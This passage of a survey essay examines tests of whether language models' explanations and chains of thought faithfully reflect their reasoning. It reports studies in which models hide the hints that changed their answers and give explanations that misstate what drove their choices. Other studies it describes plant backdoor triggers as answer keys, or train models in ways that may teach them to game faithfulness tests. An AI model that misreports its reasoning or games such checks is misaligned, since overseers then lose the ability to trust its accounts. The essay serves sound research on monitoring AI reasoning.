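- From one model to all models. Guided Backpropagation failed on Inception v3 but passed on EfficientDet-D0, so neither result holds for the method in general. Adebayo and colleagues made this mistake with failures when they called some methods independent of the model.
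- From the test's name to the property. Padmanabhan and colleagues say that sanity checks test whether a method can "correctly explain a model decision". The checks they ran only test whether its maps change. "Faithfulness test" invites the same mistake, because it names what researchers hope to measure.
- From "looks wrong" to "unfaithful". Chowdhury and colleagues treated unreadable maps as evidence that SHAPE had fooled the tests, although an accurate map can be unreadable.

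## What do passes show about language models' own explanations?

When asked, a language model can explain its answer, either afterward or beforehand as a chain of thought. The same model writes both the answer and the explanation, and researchers usually test the explanation by comparing one piece of the model's text with another.

### Comparing outputs with outputs

Like Madsen and colleagues, Parcalabescu and Frank describe these tests as checks of self-consistency, and they argue that researchers shouldn't call the result faithfulness. In Atanasova and colleagues' insertion test, for instance, the researcher compares the model's answer before an edit, its answer after the edit, and its explanation. These are all outputs, and they don't show whether the computation that produced the explanation was related to the computation that produced the answer. The two computations might not even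 use the same weights.

Parcalabescu and Frank still regard self-consistency as necessary for faithfulness, so a contradiction can count against an explanation. But they write that a "faithful" verdict on a single explanation "could only be temporary", because an untried edit might expose a contradiction. They compare the tester to a police officer who may have to question a suspect for hours before finding a contradiction in the story.

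Researchers have been slow to find such edits before. Systems trained on sentence pairs like those in e-SNLI answered correctly when given both sentences. Researchers realised only later that the systems could also answer correctly without the first sentence, which the answer was supposed to depend on. Someone chatting with a model can't wait that long to decide whether to trust an explanation.

### One model, many verdicts

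Parcalabescu and Frank ran the existing tests on the same 11 models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. (They say there are eight existing tests but name only seven.) The models are now old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The table shows the percentage of e-SNLI explanations that counted as faithful for two of the models, Meta's LLaMA 2-7b and OpenAI's much weaker GPT-2.

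| Test | An explanation fails if | LLaMA 2-7b | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual edits | An inserted word changes the answer and the explanation omits it | 65% | 58% |
| Biasing features | A suggested answer changes the model's answer and the reasoning omits it | 1% | 100% |
| Early answering | Cutting the reasoning short leaves the answer unchanged | 53% | 0% |
| Filler tokens | Replacing the reasoning with dots leaves the answer unchanged | 57% | 0% |
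| Adding mistakes | A mistake added to the reasoning leaves the answer unchanged | 58% | 0% |
| Paraphrasing | Rewording the reasoning changes the answer | 47% | 100% |

LLaMA 2-7b scores from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. With only 100 examples, chance could explain the gap between 53% and 57%, but not a gap of 64 points.

GPT-2's answers didn't change in response to the edits in the last five tests, which all concern chains of thought. An unchanged answer counts as a pass when the edit is a suggested answer or a paraphrase, so GPT-2 scores 100% on those tests. It counts as a failure when the edit shortens or corrupts the chain of thought, so GPT-2 scores 0% on the others.

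Parcalabescu and Frank take the disagreement as evidence that the tests don't measure faithfulness. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because each test checks a different condition, and an explanation could easily meet one but not another. The GPT-2 scores are more troubling, since they show that a model can pass a test because the manipulation had no effect on it.

### CC-SHAP

Parcalabescu and Frank also propose their own measure, CC-SHAP, which compares how much each input word contributed to the answer with how much it contributed to the explanation. It doesn't edit the input to provoke a contradiction.

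The contributions are Shapley values, a way of dividing credit fairly among several contributors. To calculate a word's value, the researcher hides different subsets of the input and records how much adding that word back changes the probability of the output. There are usually too many subsets to try them all, so Parcalabescu and Frank use a random sample of only 2*p* + 1 subsets for *p* words, or 41 for a 20-word input. They repeat the calculation for every word of the explanation and average the results. They also rescale the values so that long and short outputs are comparable. The score is then:

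CC-SHAP = 1 − DIV(C(P) ‖ C(E))

C(P) is the list of contributions to the prediction, C(E) is the list for the explanation, and DIV is the cosine distance between them. A score of 1 means the two lists have the same proportions. If three input words contribute 0.8, 0.2 and 0 to the prediction, but 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 to the explanation, the score is about 0.20.

On e-SNLI, average CC-SHAP scores for chains of thought ranged from −0.11 to 0.18. GPT-2 scored 0.00, so CC-SHAP does not give it a perfect score for ignoring edits. CC-SHAP also gives each explanation a numerical score, which varies little when a model regenerates its explanation, but each example takes about four minutes to process.

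Parcalabescu and Frank say that CC-SHAP is closer to the model's inner workings than the earlier tests but still measures self-consistency. One reason for caution is that CC-SHAP doesn't assess the explanation's content. In the nursing experiment, the word "she" could have influenced both GPT-3.5's choice and the reasons it wrote. The two lists of contributions might then match well even if the reasons never mentioned gender.

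Their condition that input words must contribute similarly to the answer and to a faithful explanation of it may also be too strict. A model writing full sentences may need words for grammar or context that it didn't need when choosing between three labels. A low score therefore isn't clear evidence of unfaithfulness, and nobody has established how high a score a faithful explanation should get.

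### Hints in the prompt

The "biasing features" row of the table comes from the hint test, a common test of chains of thought that Turpin and colleagues introduced in 2023. The researcher asks a question, then asks it again with a hint toward a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, its chain of thought should acknowledge the hint.

In a simplified example from Parcalabescu and Frank, a model must decide whether 3! (3 × 2 × 1) equals 3 or 6, and it correctly reasons its way to 6. When the question includes a suggestion that the answer is 3, the model writes "3! = 3" and chooses 3. It fails the test because its explanation doesn't mention the suggestion.

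Small design choices affect what a result means. *CRoS*, a 2026 paper on training models to reason more faithfully, uses only questions that the model gets right without a hint, and hints that point to a wrong answer. This makes a switch to the hinted answer less likely to be an ordinary mistake. The paper also uses open-ended questions, which make the model less likely to guess the hinted answer by chance.

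The best-known results come from Chen and colleagues (2025). *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports their finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged only 25% of the hints that had changed its answers, and DeepSeek-R1 only 39%.

Young gave similar hints to 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions. Counting the runs without hints, this took 41,832 runs. Text hints changed the answer to the suggested one in 10,276 cases, and the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also depended on the hint:

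| What the hint says | Answers changed | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Tags around the question list this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone found this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

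DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the rate that Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since the earlier test, and that the two studies may have judged acknowledgements differently.

The pass rate can depend heavily on the judge. Young's main figures come from Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the chain of thought depended on the hint to reach its answer. A second procedure passed any chain of thought that matched certain phrases, such as the professor "believes", and sent the rest to three other models. Its overall pass rate was 82.6%. For Qwen3.5-27B, the rate was 68.3% under the first procedure and 98.9% under the second. A model that writes "the professor believes it's B, but I'll work it out myself" and then chooses B has mentioned the hint without saying that it affected the answer.

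The result also depends on which text the researcher reads. In a rougher keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning traces but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young takes this to suggest that models recognise the hint's influence and "systematically suppress" it. But the prompt told the models to select one answer, so many may have just given a short reply. The gap is still a good reason not to treat a final answer as a summary of the reasoning.

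A chain of thought that acknowledges the hint is probably right about one influence on the answer. As with the insertion test, it could still be wrong about how the model used the hint or about everything else.

### Incomplete or false?

A failed hint test is also open to dispute. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that an explanation that omits a hint is incomplete but not necessarily false, since any readable account of a model leaves things out.

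The 3! example illustrates why this objection matters. Suppose the hint led the model to write "3! = 3", and that statement then led it to choose 3. The chain of thought would accurately describe the last step but omit the hint that led to it. Zaman and Srivastava report evidence that some of a hint's influence can pass through a chain of thought that never mentions the hint. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises other possibilities, including a slight bias that builds up over many sentences without appearing openly in any of them.

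Zaman and Srivastava first replicated the usual result. They gave three types of hint to three small models, and in every setting at least 80% of the chains of thought did not mention the hint that had changed the answer. They then ran two other tests on the chains of thought that left out the hint. In one, they replaced the chain of thought with dots, as in Parcalabescu and Frank's comparison. In the other, they trained the model to forget a single reasoning step and checked whether its answer changed.

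Many of the explanations counted as failures also passed a test. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the chains of thought that the forgetting test could assess contained a step that affected the answer. More than 20% passed the dots test in many settings, and as many as 60% did in one.

These passes can't make up for the failures if a faithful explanation has to mention the hint. The passes show only that the chain of thought, or something the model had learned about one of its steps, mattered to the answer. The disagreement is over whether faithfulness requires mentioning the hint.

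Zaman and Srivastava also asked the models to answer each question many times. They reasoned that if a model left out a hint because its explanation was compressed, another attempt might include it, whereas a truly unfaithful model would keep omitting it. Their metric, faithful@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts mentions the hint. With the hint about a Stanford professor, faithful@k rose to nearly 90% for gemma-3-4b after 16 attempts but stayed below 50% for the other two models. More attempts made little difference when the hint was in metadata or a pattern of black squares.

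A model could reach the 90% figure with only a 13.4% chance of mentioning the hint on each of 16 attempts, since 1 − 0.866^16 is about 0.90. A single chain of thought from that model would leave out the hint about 87% of the time. The result shows that the tested model can mention the hint, but not that compression is why it usually doesn't.

A missing hint therefore refutes the claim that a chain of thought mentions everything that changed the answer, but not the claim that its steps contributed to the answer. Zaman and Srivastava claim only that missing hint words don't prove unfaithfulness by themselves. An incomplete explanation can still mislead people badly. A hiring manager who read GPT-3.5's reasons for choosing a nurse would want to know that gender affected the choice, even if every reason in the text had also contributed to it.

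### Models that ignore the hint

Some newer models rarely follow these hints. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, call this the vanishing signal problem. In an online summary of the paper, they write that Claude Opus 4 began to reliably ignore the hints and that Anthropic retired the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They quote that model's system card, in which Anthropic says it does "not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

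A model that resists a misleading hint is behaving well, but its explanation remains untested, as it does when an inserted word doesn't change the answer. GPT-2's explanations also went untested, but because the model was too weak to respond to the edits.

Suppose a researcher gives a model hints on 1,000 questions. The model changes its answer on five and acknowledges the hint on two of those. If unchanged answers count as passes, the model passes on 997 questions, or 99.7%. If only changed answers count, its pass rate is 40%, but five cases are so few that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 85%.

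The problem doesn't affect every current model. In Young's experiments, hints changed between 20.2% and 44.6% of answers, depending on the model. Those hints were unusually explicit, and all 12 models had open weights, so these results don't contradict what Mayne and colleagues say about the strongest proprietary models.

### Can explanations help predict behaviour?

Mayne and colleagues propose a simulation test that doesn't depend on fooling the model. Its inputs come from real records instead of invented edits.

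In one task, a model receives a short description of a patient, with details such as age range, type of chest pain and cholesterol. It answers whether the patient has heart disease and explains its answer. The researchers pick another patient from the same dataset whose record differs in at most two features. A second model, the predictor, receives both descriptions and the first model's answer for the original patient. It predicts the first model's answer for the new patient, once without the explanation and once with it.

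The measure is called normalized simulatability gain, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 80%, they remove 10 of the 30 percentage points of error, so the NSG is 33%. A score of 0 means the explanations didn't help, and a negative score means they made the predictions worse. Unlike in some earlier simulation tests, an explanation gets no credit for repeating the question or the original answer, because the predictor already has both.

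The study covered 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. It used five predictors and seven datasets, with 1,000 pairs of inputs from each dataset. Explanations raised average accuracy for every model, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points, and the NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. The NSG also varied widely by topic, from 6.0% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes. For some combinations of model and dataset, the gain was indistinguishable from zero or explanations made predictions worse.

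Explanations misled all five predictors in 5.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 15.1% for the tiny Qwen 3 0.6B. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and said it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve, although its explanation had given every predictor good reason to expect it to continue again.

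Part of the remaining error arises because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated how well a predictor could do if it knew each model's most likely answer to every question. For Qwen3-32B, this estimated maximum NSG was 77.8%, compared with the 35.6% they measured. Most of the shortfall from 100% therefore wasn't due to random variation in the answers.

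### What the gain in prediction establishes

An explanation could help a predictor without describing the model that wrote it, for example by pointing out that age is important in heart disease. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. The table shows the NSG with each kind of explanation for the top three models in each family.

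| Family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

A model's own explanations were better in every family, and the differences are too consistent to be chance. But the other model's explanation provided between 88% and 95% of the benefit, even though that model wasn't involved in the decision. This may be because different models judge these cases in similar ways, in which case both explanations could be fairly accurate. It may also be because a sensible remark about heart disease helps anyone predict a sensible model's decisions.

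Mayne and colleagues attribute the extra few points to privileged self-knowledge, information about a model's own decisions that an outside observer can't get. That is possible, but each outside model explained an answer it happened to share with the original model, without first studying hundreds of the original model's answers. An observer that had studied them might have matched the original model's own explanations.

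In the opinion paper *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) doubt that models have such self-knowledge. They argue that a model has no access to the process that produced its answer, so its explanation is unlikely to be real introspection. The advantage that Mayne and colleagues found is some evidence against this. It appeared even for Gemma 3 models, which don't write a hidden reasoning trace they could consult. But the same learned associations could shape both a model's answer and its explanation, even if the explanation isn't a report on the answer.

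Even a perfect score wouldn't show that an explanation correctly describes the process behind a model's outputs. Mayne and colleagues call explanations with an NSG of 1 "perfectly faithful", but their test checks only predictions. In the XOR example, the explanation of Model 1 predicted every output of Model 2 but misdescribed how Model 2 worked.

Mayne and colleagues show that, on these datasets, someone who reads a model's explanation will, on average, predict its behaviour on similar cases better than someone who sees only its answer. They acknowledge that an average improvement may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case. They also say it is unknown whether the result would hold for a model with an incentive to hide its reasoning.

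### Would another run give the same verdict?

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a different answer and explanation each time. Herrewijnen and colleagues therefore argue that researchers shouldn't treat the output of a single run as definitive evidence of faithfulness.

Parcalabescu and Frank ran their tests three times on the same 100 ComVE examples with seven of the models, and the existing tests gave quite different scores each time. Some of these tests depend on whether an explanation contains a particular word, which can change from one run to the next.

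A faithful explanation can also fail a hint test by chance, because the test compares two runs and the model's answer can vary between them. Suppose a model answers a four-option question correctly 70% of the time and picks each wrong option 10% of the time, and a hint suggesting one of the wrong options has no effect on it. The chance that the model doesn't pick that option without the hint but does pick it with the hint is 90% × 10%, or 9%. In those cases, the model would seem to have followed the hint, and a faithful explanation would fail because it wouldn't mention the hint.

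Young turned off the random choice of words, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that small changes such as removing a comma can alter a model's answer. Any added sentence might do the same, whatever it says. Researchers could check by adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length and counting how often the model switches to the same wrong option.

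A single run can still provide evidence about the explanation it produced, which matters to anyone who bases a decision on that explanation. To support a claim about how the model usually explains itself, researchers need to run both the original and the edited prompt repeatedly and report how often the explanations pass.

### Training on the test

Several researchers now want to use faithfulness tests to train models. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) make the general case in *Position*. They propose scoring a model 0 when a group of its outputs is consistent and −1 when it isn't, then training the model to raise its average score. In one of their examples, a model's chain of thought should correctly imply how the model behaves when someone changes a factor the model called decisive.

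Training can make a model's description of itself match its behaviour by changing either the description or the behaviour. For example, if a model claims to ignore gender, training it to ignore gender makes the claim more accurate. But a model could also become consistent by giving answers so cautious and vague that it never contradicts itself. Pres and colleagues recognise this risk and recommend also rewarding helpful, specific answers.

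Hase and Potts (2026) tried a form of this training in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. They add a hint to a question, and the model writes a chain of thought and an answer. A second model reads these and predicts what the first would have answered without the hint. Training rewards chains of thought that lead to correct predictions. If a chain of thought leads to a wrong prediction, the model rewrites it to say that the hint influenced the answer, and is then trained on the new version if that leads to a correct prediction.

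They score the results with a measure called the G-mean:

G-mean = √(recall × specificity)

Recall is the share of hint-driven answers that the second model detects. Specificity is the share of unaffected answers that it does not flag. A model cannot score well by attributing every answer to the hint, because its recall would be 1 but its specificity would be 0, giving it a score of 0.

The training raised the score on hints by about 35 points. On more general changes to the question, such as asking about a different substance, similar training improved the second model's predictions by only 2 points. The improvement also did not carry over to hints against an answer instead of for one. A model that had learned to report whatever influenced it should have improved on those hints too, which suggests that the model had partly learned to report a particular kind of hint.

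Training can make a model more faithful and make its passes less informative at the same time. In the hospital example, a method with a 30% chance of being faithful had an 89% chance after passing a test that only 5% of unfaithful methods pass. Suppose training raises the initial chance to 50%, but also teaches the unfaithful ones what the test looks for, so that 60% of them now pass. The chance after a pass is then:

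(0.50 × 0.95) / (0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.60) ≈ 0.61

Before testing, the trained method is more likely to be faithful than the untrained one was, yet a pass leaves much more doubt about it. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the calculation shows why a pass on the test used in training needs support from a different test. Zaman and Srivastava make a related complaint that hint tests could encourage developers to train models to mention hints instead of reporting what influenced their decisions.

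Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, avoid rewarding the model for passing faithfulness tests. They want information to flow from the prompt through the chain of thought to the answer, with no shortcut from prompt to answer. One of their methods leaves the reward unchanged but stops training from strengthening the shortcut. They measure the shortcut by comparing how sensitive the answer is to the prompt with how sensitive it is to the chain of thought.

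One check of a set of faithfulness measures compared two models on hinted questions. Four other language models, acting as judges, found that Qwen3-8B acknowledged 89.4% of the hints that changed its answers and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B acknowledged 54.3%. Several measures correctly ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful, but one reversed the order. This is a weak check, because a measure that ranked two models at random would be right half the time. The correct ranking also came from another faithfulness test, which has all the problems of judging what counts as an acknowledgement.

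Jia and colleagues report that their training made shortcuts more visible in the chain of thought. In their most demanding experiment, they trained a model on mathematics problems without hints and added wrong hints only after training, so the model couldn't have learned a stock way of acknowledging them. In some settings, the trained models also followed wrong hints less often, which is an improvement but leaves fewer changed answers on which to test their explanations.

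## Can tests be checked on models whose reasoning is known?

Nobody has a full record of how an ordinary model reaches its outputs, but researchers can build a model whose reasoning they partly know. For example, they can train it on data where one feature determines the label, then check whether an explanation method finds that feature. If they also have explanations they know are wrong, they can count how many pass a faithfulness test. The hospital in the earlier example had to invent this figure.

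### Planting a shortcut

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, used this approach to compare saliency methods for text classifiers. A shortcut is a simple rule that works on the training data but may fail elsewhere. Some classifiers trained on IMDb reviews, for instance, learn to ignore most of the text when it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". Bastings and colleagues planted shortcuts of their own in six steps:

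1. Choose a rule. In the simplest one, each of two made-up words gives away one of the two labels.
2. Copy some examples from a real dataset, insert the made-up words at random positions, and set the labels by the rule. Add these to the original data, making it 20% larger, and build a separate test set in which every example follows the rule.
3. Train one model on the mixed data and another on the original data.
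4. Check that the first model has learned the rule and that nothing else in the text predicts the label.
5. Produce saliency maps for the first model.
6. Count how many of the planted words are at the top of each map.

The fourth step makes the planted words usable as an answer key. The models trained on mixed data got at least 99.7% of the rule-based examples right, while those trained on the original data got 50%, which is chance. The rest of the text therefore didn't help, so the first group must have used the planted words.

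Two harder rules each involve a pair of words. In one, a made-up word determines the label only if a second made-up word is also present. In the other, both words appear and their order determines the label. The table shows the share of planted words that two methods ranked at the top for SST, the set of single sentences. BERT is an early Google language model, and the LSTM is the older type of network that Jain and Wallace tested.

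| Model and method | One word | Word in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| BERT, gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| LSTM, gradient | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| LSTM, gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |

The two methods rank in opposite order on BERT and the LSTM. Success on the one-word rule is also weak evidence that a method will succeed on the harder rules. For the LSTM on the longer IMDb reviews, gradient × input found the word every time under the one-word rule, but only 35% of the words when the label depended on a word in context.

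Small settings mattered as much as the choice of method. BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers, so a word's gradient is also a list, which has to be reduced to one score. Using the overall size of the gradient gave the 0.99 in the table, while averaging its values gave about 0.4, perhaps because positive and negative values cancel out. Bastings and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

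### Making the model depend on the shortcut

A planted feature doesn't reliably show what a correct explanation should highlight if the model can classify accurately without using it. An earlier study gave photographs of dogs and birds backgrounds that perfectly matched the labels, and assumed that a correct saliency map would highlight only the background. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, trained a model on the same data and found that it could classify the images accurately from the background alone or from the animal alone, so a map that highlighted the animal might have been right.

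They made the original features useless by replacing the true labels on photographs of two similar bird species with random ones. They then altered every image that had one of the two labels, for example by adding a watermark, and left the other images alone. A model that ignored the watermark would get about half the answers right. On 200 test images, its chance of getting 95% right would be less than 1 in 10^43.

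The labels don't have to be completely random. If researchers keep each label with probability *r* and flip it otherwise, a model that ignores the watermark has an expected accuracy of at most max(*r*, 1 − *r*). With *r* = 0.8, a model that reliably scores above 80% must be using the watermark to some extent.

A model may also rely on the absence of a watermark, so for unmarked images, Zhou and colleagues counted a map as correct if it highlighted where the watermark would have been.

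They trained 100 classifiers with five kinds of alteration, including blurring and brightness changes, and 70% of the classifiers scored above 95%. Correct maps for these should have put nearly all their weight on the altered region. None of the five saliency methods consistently produced such maps. SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, did best. When the region covered 40% of the image, SHAP put an average of 69% of the weight there, compared with the 40% expected from a random map.

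Zhou and colleagues also tested attention, using beer reviews with random labels. They changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labelled positive, and to "a" in those labelled negative. The model scored over 97%, so it must have been using these words. These words made up 7.9% of the text and received 8.6% of the attention.

Jain and Wallace had to infer from other measures which words mattered, whereas here the answer was known. The result is strong evidence against reading attention weights as a list of the input words that determined the output. The weights may still have mattered to the computation, because in this type of network a high weight on "beer" can also pass on information about the "the" before it.

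### Growing a backdoor

Planted features can also replace erasure tests, which sometimes give absurd results. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that flagged a piece of code as vulnerable to attack. For each of two saliency methods, deleting the 20% of words it ranked highest lowered the model's confidence by about 72%, but deleting a random 20% lowered it by 88%.

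He and his colleagues suspected that deletion was producing strange inputs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, an automatic detector flagged 10% of the original images as unlike the training data, and 64% after the important pixels were deleted.

They instead trained backdoors into their models. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model give a particular answer whenever the input contains a trigger, such as a white square in the corner of an image. The first test follows the backdoor as it develops:

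1. Train an ordinary model further on data that includes images with the trigger, all labelled with the chosen answer.
2. Save copies of the model along the way.
3. Give each copy an image with the trigger, and record the probability of the chosen answer.
4. Record how much of the trigger falls within the top 10% of pixels on the saliency map.
5. Calculate the correlation between the two records.

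In one example, the ordinary gradient scored 0.979. LIME, which hides random parts of the input and fits a simple model to the results, scored 0.607. The second test uses only the finished model and reveals the trigger in stages, from 10% of it to 100%. In the example given for this test, the gradient scored −0.880 and integrated gradients scored 0.948. (A third test has no backdoor, and checks whether the maps change most when the model is learning most.)

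The opposite scores for the gradient suggest that neither test should be used alone. The correlation also ignores scale. A map whose coverage of the trigger rose from 1% to 5%, exactly in step with the probability, would score a perfect 1 while missing at least 95% of the trigger.

Averaged over the three tests, integrated gradients was among the best methods on all three image datasets. Bastings and colleagues had found it much worse than the gradient at identifying shortcuts in BERT. Both results can be right, since they concern different models and data, but neither supports a general claim about integrated gradients.

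He and colleagues deliberately chose triggers that models learn easily. This makes the answer key more reliable, because the model is more likely to use the whole trigger. But an easily learned trigger may also be easier for an explanation method to find than the features an ordinary model uses.

### Editing what a model knows

Planted shortcuts show whether a method finds a known feature. To check a faithfulness test, researchers also need explanations they know are unfaithful. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) produces these by editing facts in language models.

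Suppose we edit one copy of a model to give Berlin as the capital of France and another copy to give London. If we then ask "Is Paris the capital of France?", both copies should answer "No", but for different reasons. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second.

They then give a test both explanations for the same copy and see which scores higher. The test's diagnosticity is the share of pairs in which the faithful explanation wins, with a tie counting as half a win:

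D = (wins + ½ × ties) / pairs

A test that gave random scores would have a diagnosticity of about 0.5. Zaman and Srivastava used four tasks, each designed so that the two edited copies give the same answer for different reasons:

- FactCheck asks yes-or-no questions about a single fact, like the one about Paris.
- Analogy asks the model to complete comparisons such as "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to" a country. One copy can use the fact that both cities are capitals. In the other, the capitals have changed, so it has to rely on Athens and Paris being cities in those countries.
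- Object Counting asks, for example, how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. The answer is two, and it stays two if an edit makes the countertop a fruit and the grape a piece of furniture.
- Multi-hop has 200 questions that require several facts, one of which the researchers change.

In the main experiments, they made the edits by stating the new facts in the prompt, and wrote the explanations to match. The table shows each test's diagnosticity for Qwen-2.5-7B and then Gemma-2-9B.

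| Test | FactCheck | Analogy | Object Counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | 0.83, 0.89 | 0.56, 0.81 | 0.63, 0.84 | 0.68, 0.59 |
| Early answering | 0.76, 0.84 | 0.53, 0.86 | 0.57, 0.72 | 0.47, 0.44 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.53, 0.43 | 0.59, 0.64 | 0.61, 0.58 | 0.54, 0.40 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56, 0.53 | 0.54, 0.43 | 0.43, 0.39 | 0.45, 0.53 |
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | 0.56, 0.60 | 0.32, 0.94 | 0.54, 0.51 | 0.44, 0.49 |
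| CC-SHAP, explanation after the answer | 0.55, 0.54 | 0.35, 0.90 | 0.55, 0.47 | 0.44, 0.66 |
| Simulatability | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.51 |

The filler tokens test, which replaces the reasoning with dots, did best overall. It was significantly better than chance on every task with both models, by 6 to 39 percentage points. Zaman and Srivastava write that no other test beat chance on Multi-hop, although CC-SHAP's 0.66 looks too high to be luck with 200 questions.

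### Do unfaithful explanations pass as often as faithful ones?

The first four tests in the table originally gave only a pass or a fail. Zaman and Srivastava changed them to measure how far the probability of the model's answer moved. On Qwen, the filler tokens test had a diagnosticity of 0.83 on FactCheck with this change, but 0.50 in its pass-or-fail version. Over all four tests and tasks, the diagnosticity of the pass-or-fail versions ranged from 0.44 to 0.57.

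For a pass-or-fail test, diagnosticity reveals something about the pass rates. Call the share of faithful explanations that pass *p*_F and the share of unfaithful ones *p*_U. The faithful explanation wins when it passes and the other fails, and loses when the reverse happens. Wins minus losses, as a share of all pairs, therefore equals *p*_F − *p*_U, which gives:

D = ½ + ½ (*p*_F − *p*_U)

A diagnosticity of 0.50 means faithful and unfaithful explanations passed equally often, so passing that version of the filler tokens test was no evidence of faithfulness in this experiment. The best result, 0.57 for paraphrasing on FactCheck, means faithful explanations passed about 14 percentage points more often than unfaithful ones. The worst, 0.44 for filler tokens on Object Counting, means unfaithful explanations passed about 11 points more often than faithful ones.

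The formula doesn't apply to the numerical versions. If every faithful explanation scored 0.9 and every unfaithful one 0.8, the diagnosticity would be a perfect 1, but a researcher who passed everything above 0.5 would pass the unfaithful ones too. To use a numerical score as a test, a researcher has to choose a cut-off and then count how many known unfaithful explanations exceed it.

### Did the edits work?

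All of these figures depend on each edit having changed the model's reasoning as intended. Zaman and Srivastava checked this by comparing the probabilities that each edited model assigned to the two explanations, since the faithful one should get the higher probability. It nearly always did on FactCheck, but it did so less than half the time on Analogy. They suspect that the Analogy edits conflicted with well-known facts about capital cities.

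Many of the Analogy pairs may therefore have the wrong labels, which makes the scores of 0.32 and 0.94 for CC-SHAP very hard to interpret. Zaman and Srivastava also tried MEMIT, a method that changes a model's weights instead of its prompt. Its edits worked better on Analogy and Object Counting but much worse on FactCheck.

Even the good result on FactCheck is indirect. A model may find "Berlin is the capital of France" more probable because that claim is in the prompt, whether or not it used the claim to answer. A test might also give the faithful explanation a higher score only because that explanation repeats the prompt. It would be more convincing to ask the edited model other questions that depend on the new fact, such as which country's capital is on the River Spree.

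The method can't assess every test either. The insertion test, for example, needs the model to write a new explanation after each change to the input, so researchers can't run it on explanations they wrote in advance.

### Asking experts to label the reasoning

Researchers can also collect chains of thought from unedited models and ask people which are unfaithful. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this for more than 1,000 chains of thought from four models, covering logic, mathematics, biology and general factual questions. Two experts looked for signs that the model had justified an answer it had already chosen, or that its steps didn't connect the question to the answer. The most common sign was a skipped step.

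The experts reached high final agreement (Cohen's kappa between 81 and 97, where 100 is perfect) by discussing their disagreements and discarding the cases they couldn't resolve. The labels they agreed on could still have been wrong about the model.

Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human judgment applies here, because the experts could see only the text and so may have been judging its plausibility. A chain of thought that skips a step looks suspicious, but the model may have computed the step without writing it down. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they used observable signs as substitutes for the model's reasoning, and they leave the question of whether the two match to future work.

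They tested 11 ways of detecting unfaithful reasoning against the experts' labels. The best was usually another language model that read the whole chain of thought, with F1 scores from 41.6 to 79.2 out of 100. These scores could mean that the model is good at detecting unfaithfulness, or that it flags the same kinds of writing that human experts find suspicious.

### Wrong answers and unfaithful reasoning

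A later analysis of the same labels gives another reason for caution. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, found that 233 of the 340 unfaithful chains of thought, or 69%, led to wrong answers. (The share was about 52% in an earlier version of the labels.)

Each detector was measured by AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen unfaithful chain of thought a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen faithful one. Guessing scores 0.5. Calling a chain of thought unfaithful whenever its answer was wrong scored 0.696, and none of the automatic measures tested did better. A judge based on GPT-4o-mini scored 0.782.

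Because a detector could do well by spotting wrong answers, they also tested correct and wrong answers separately:

| Detector | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
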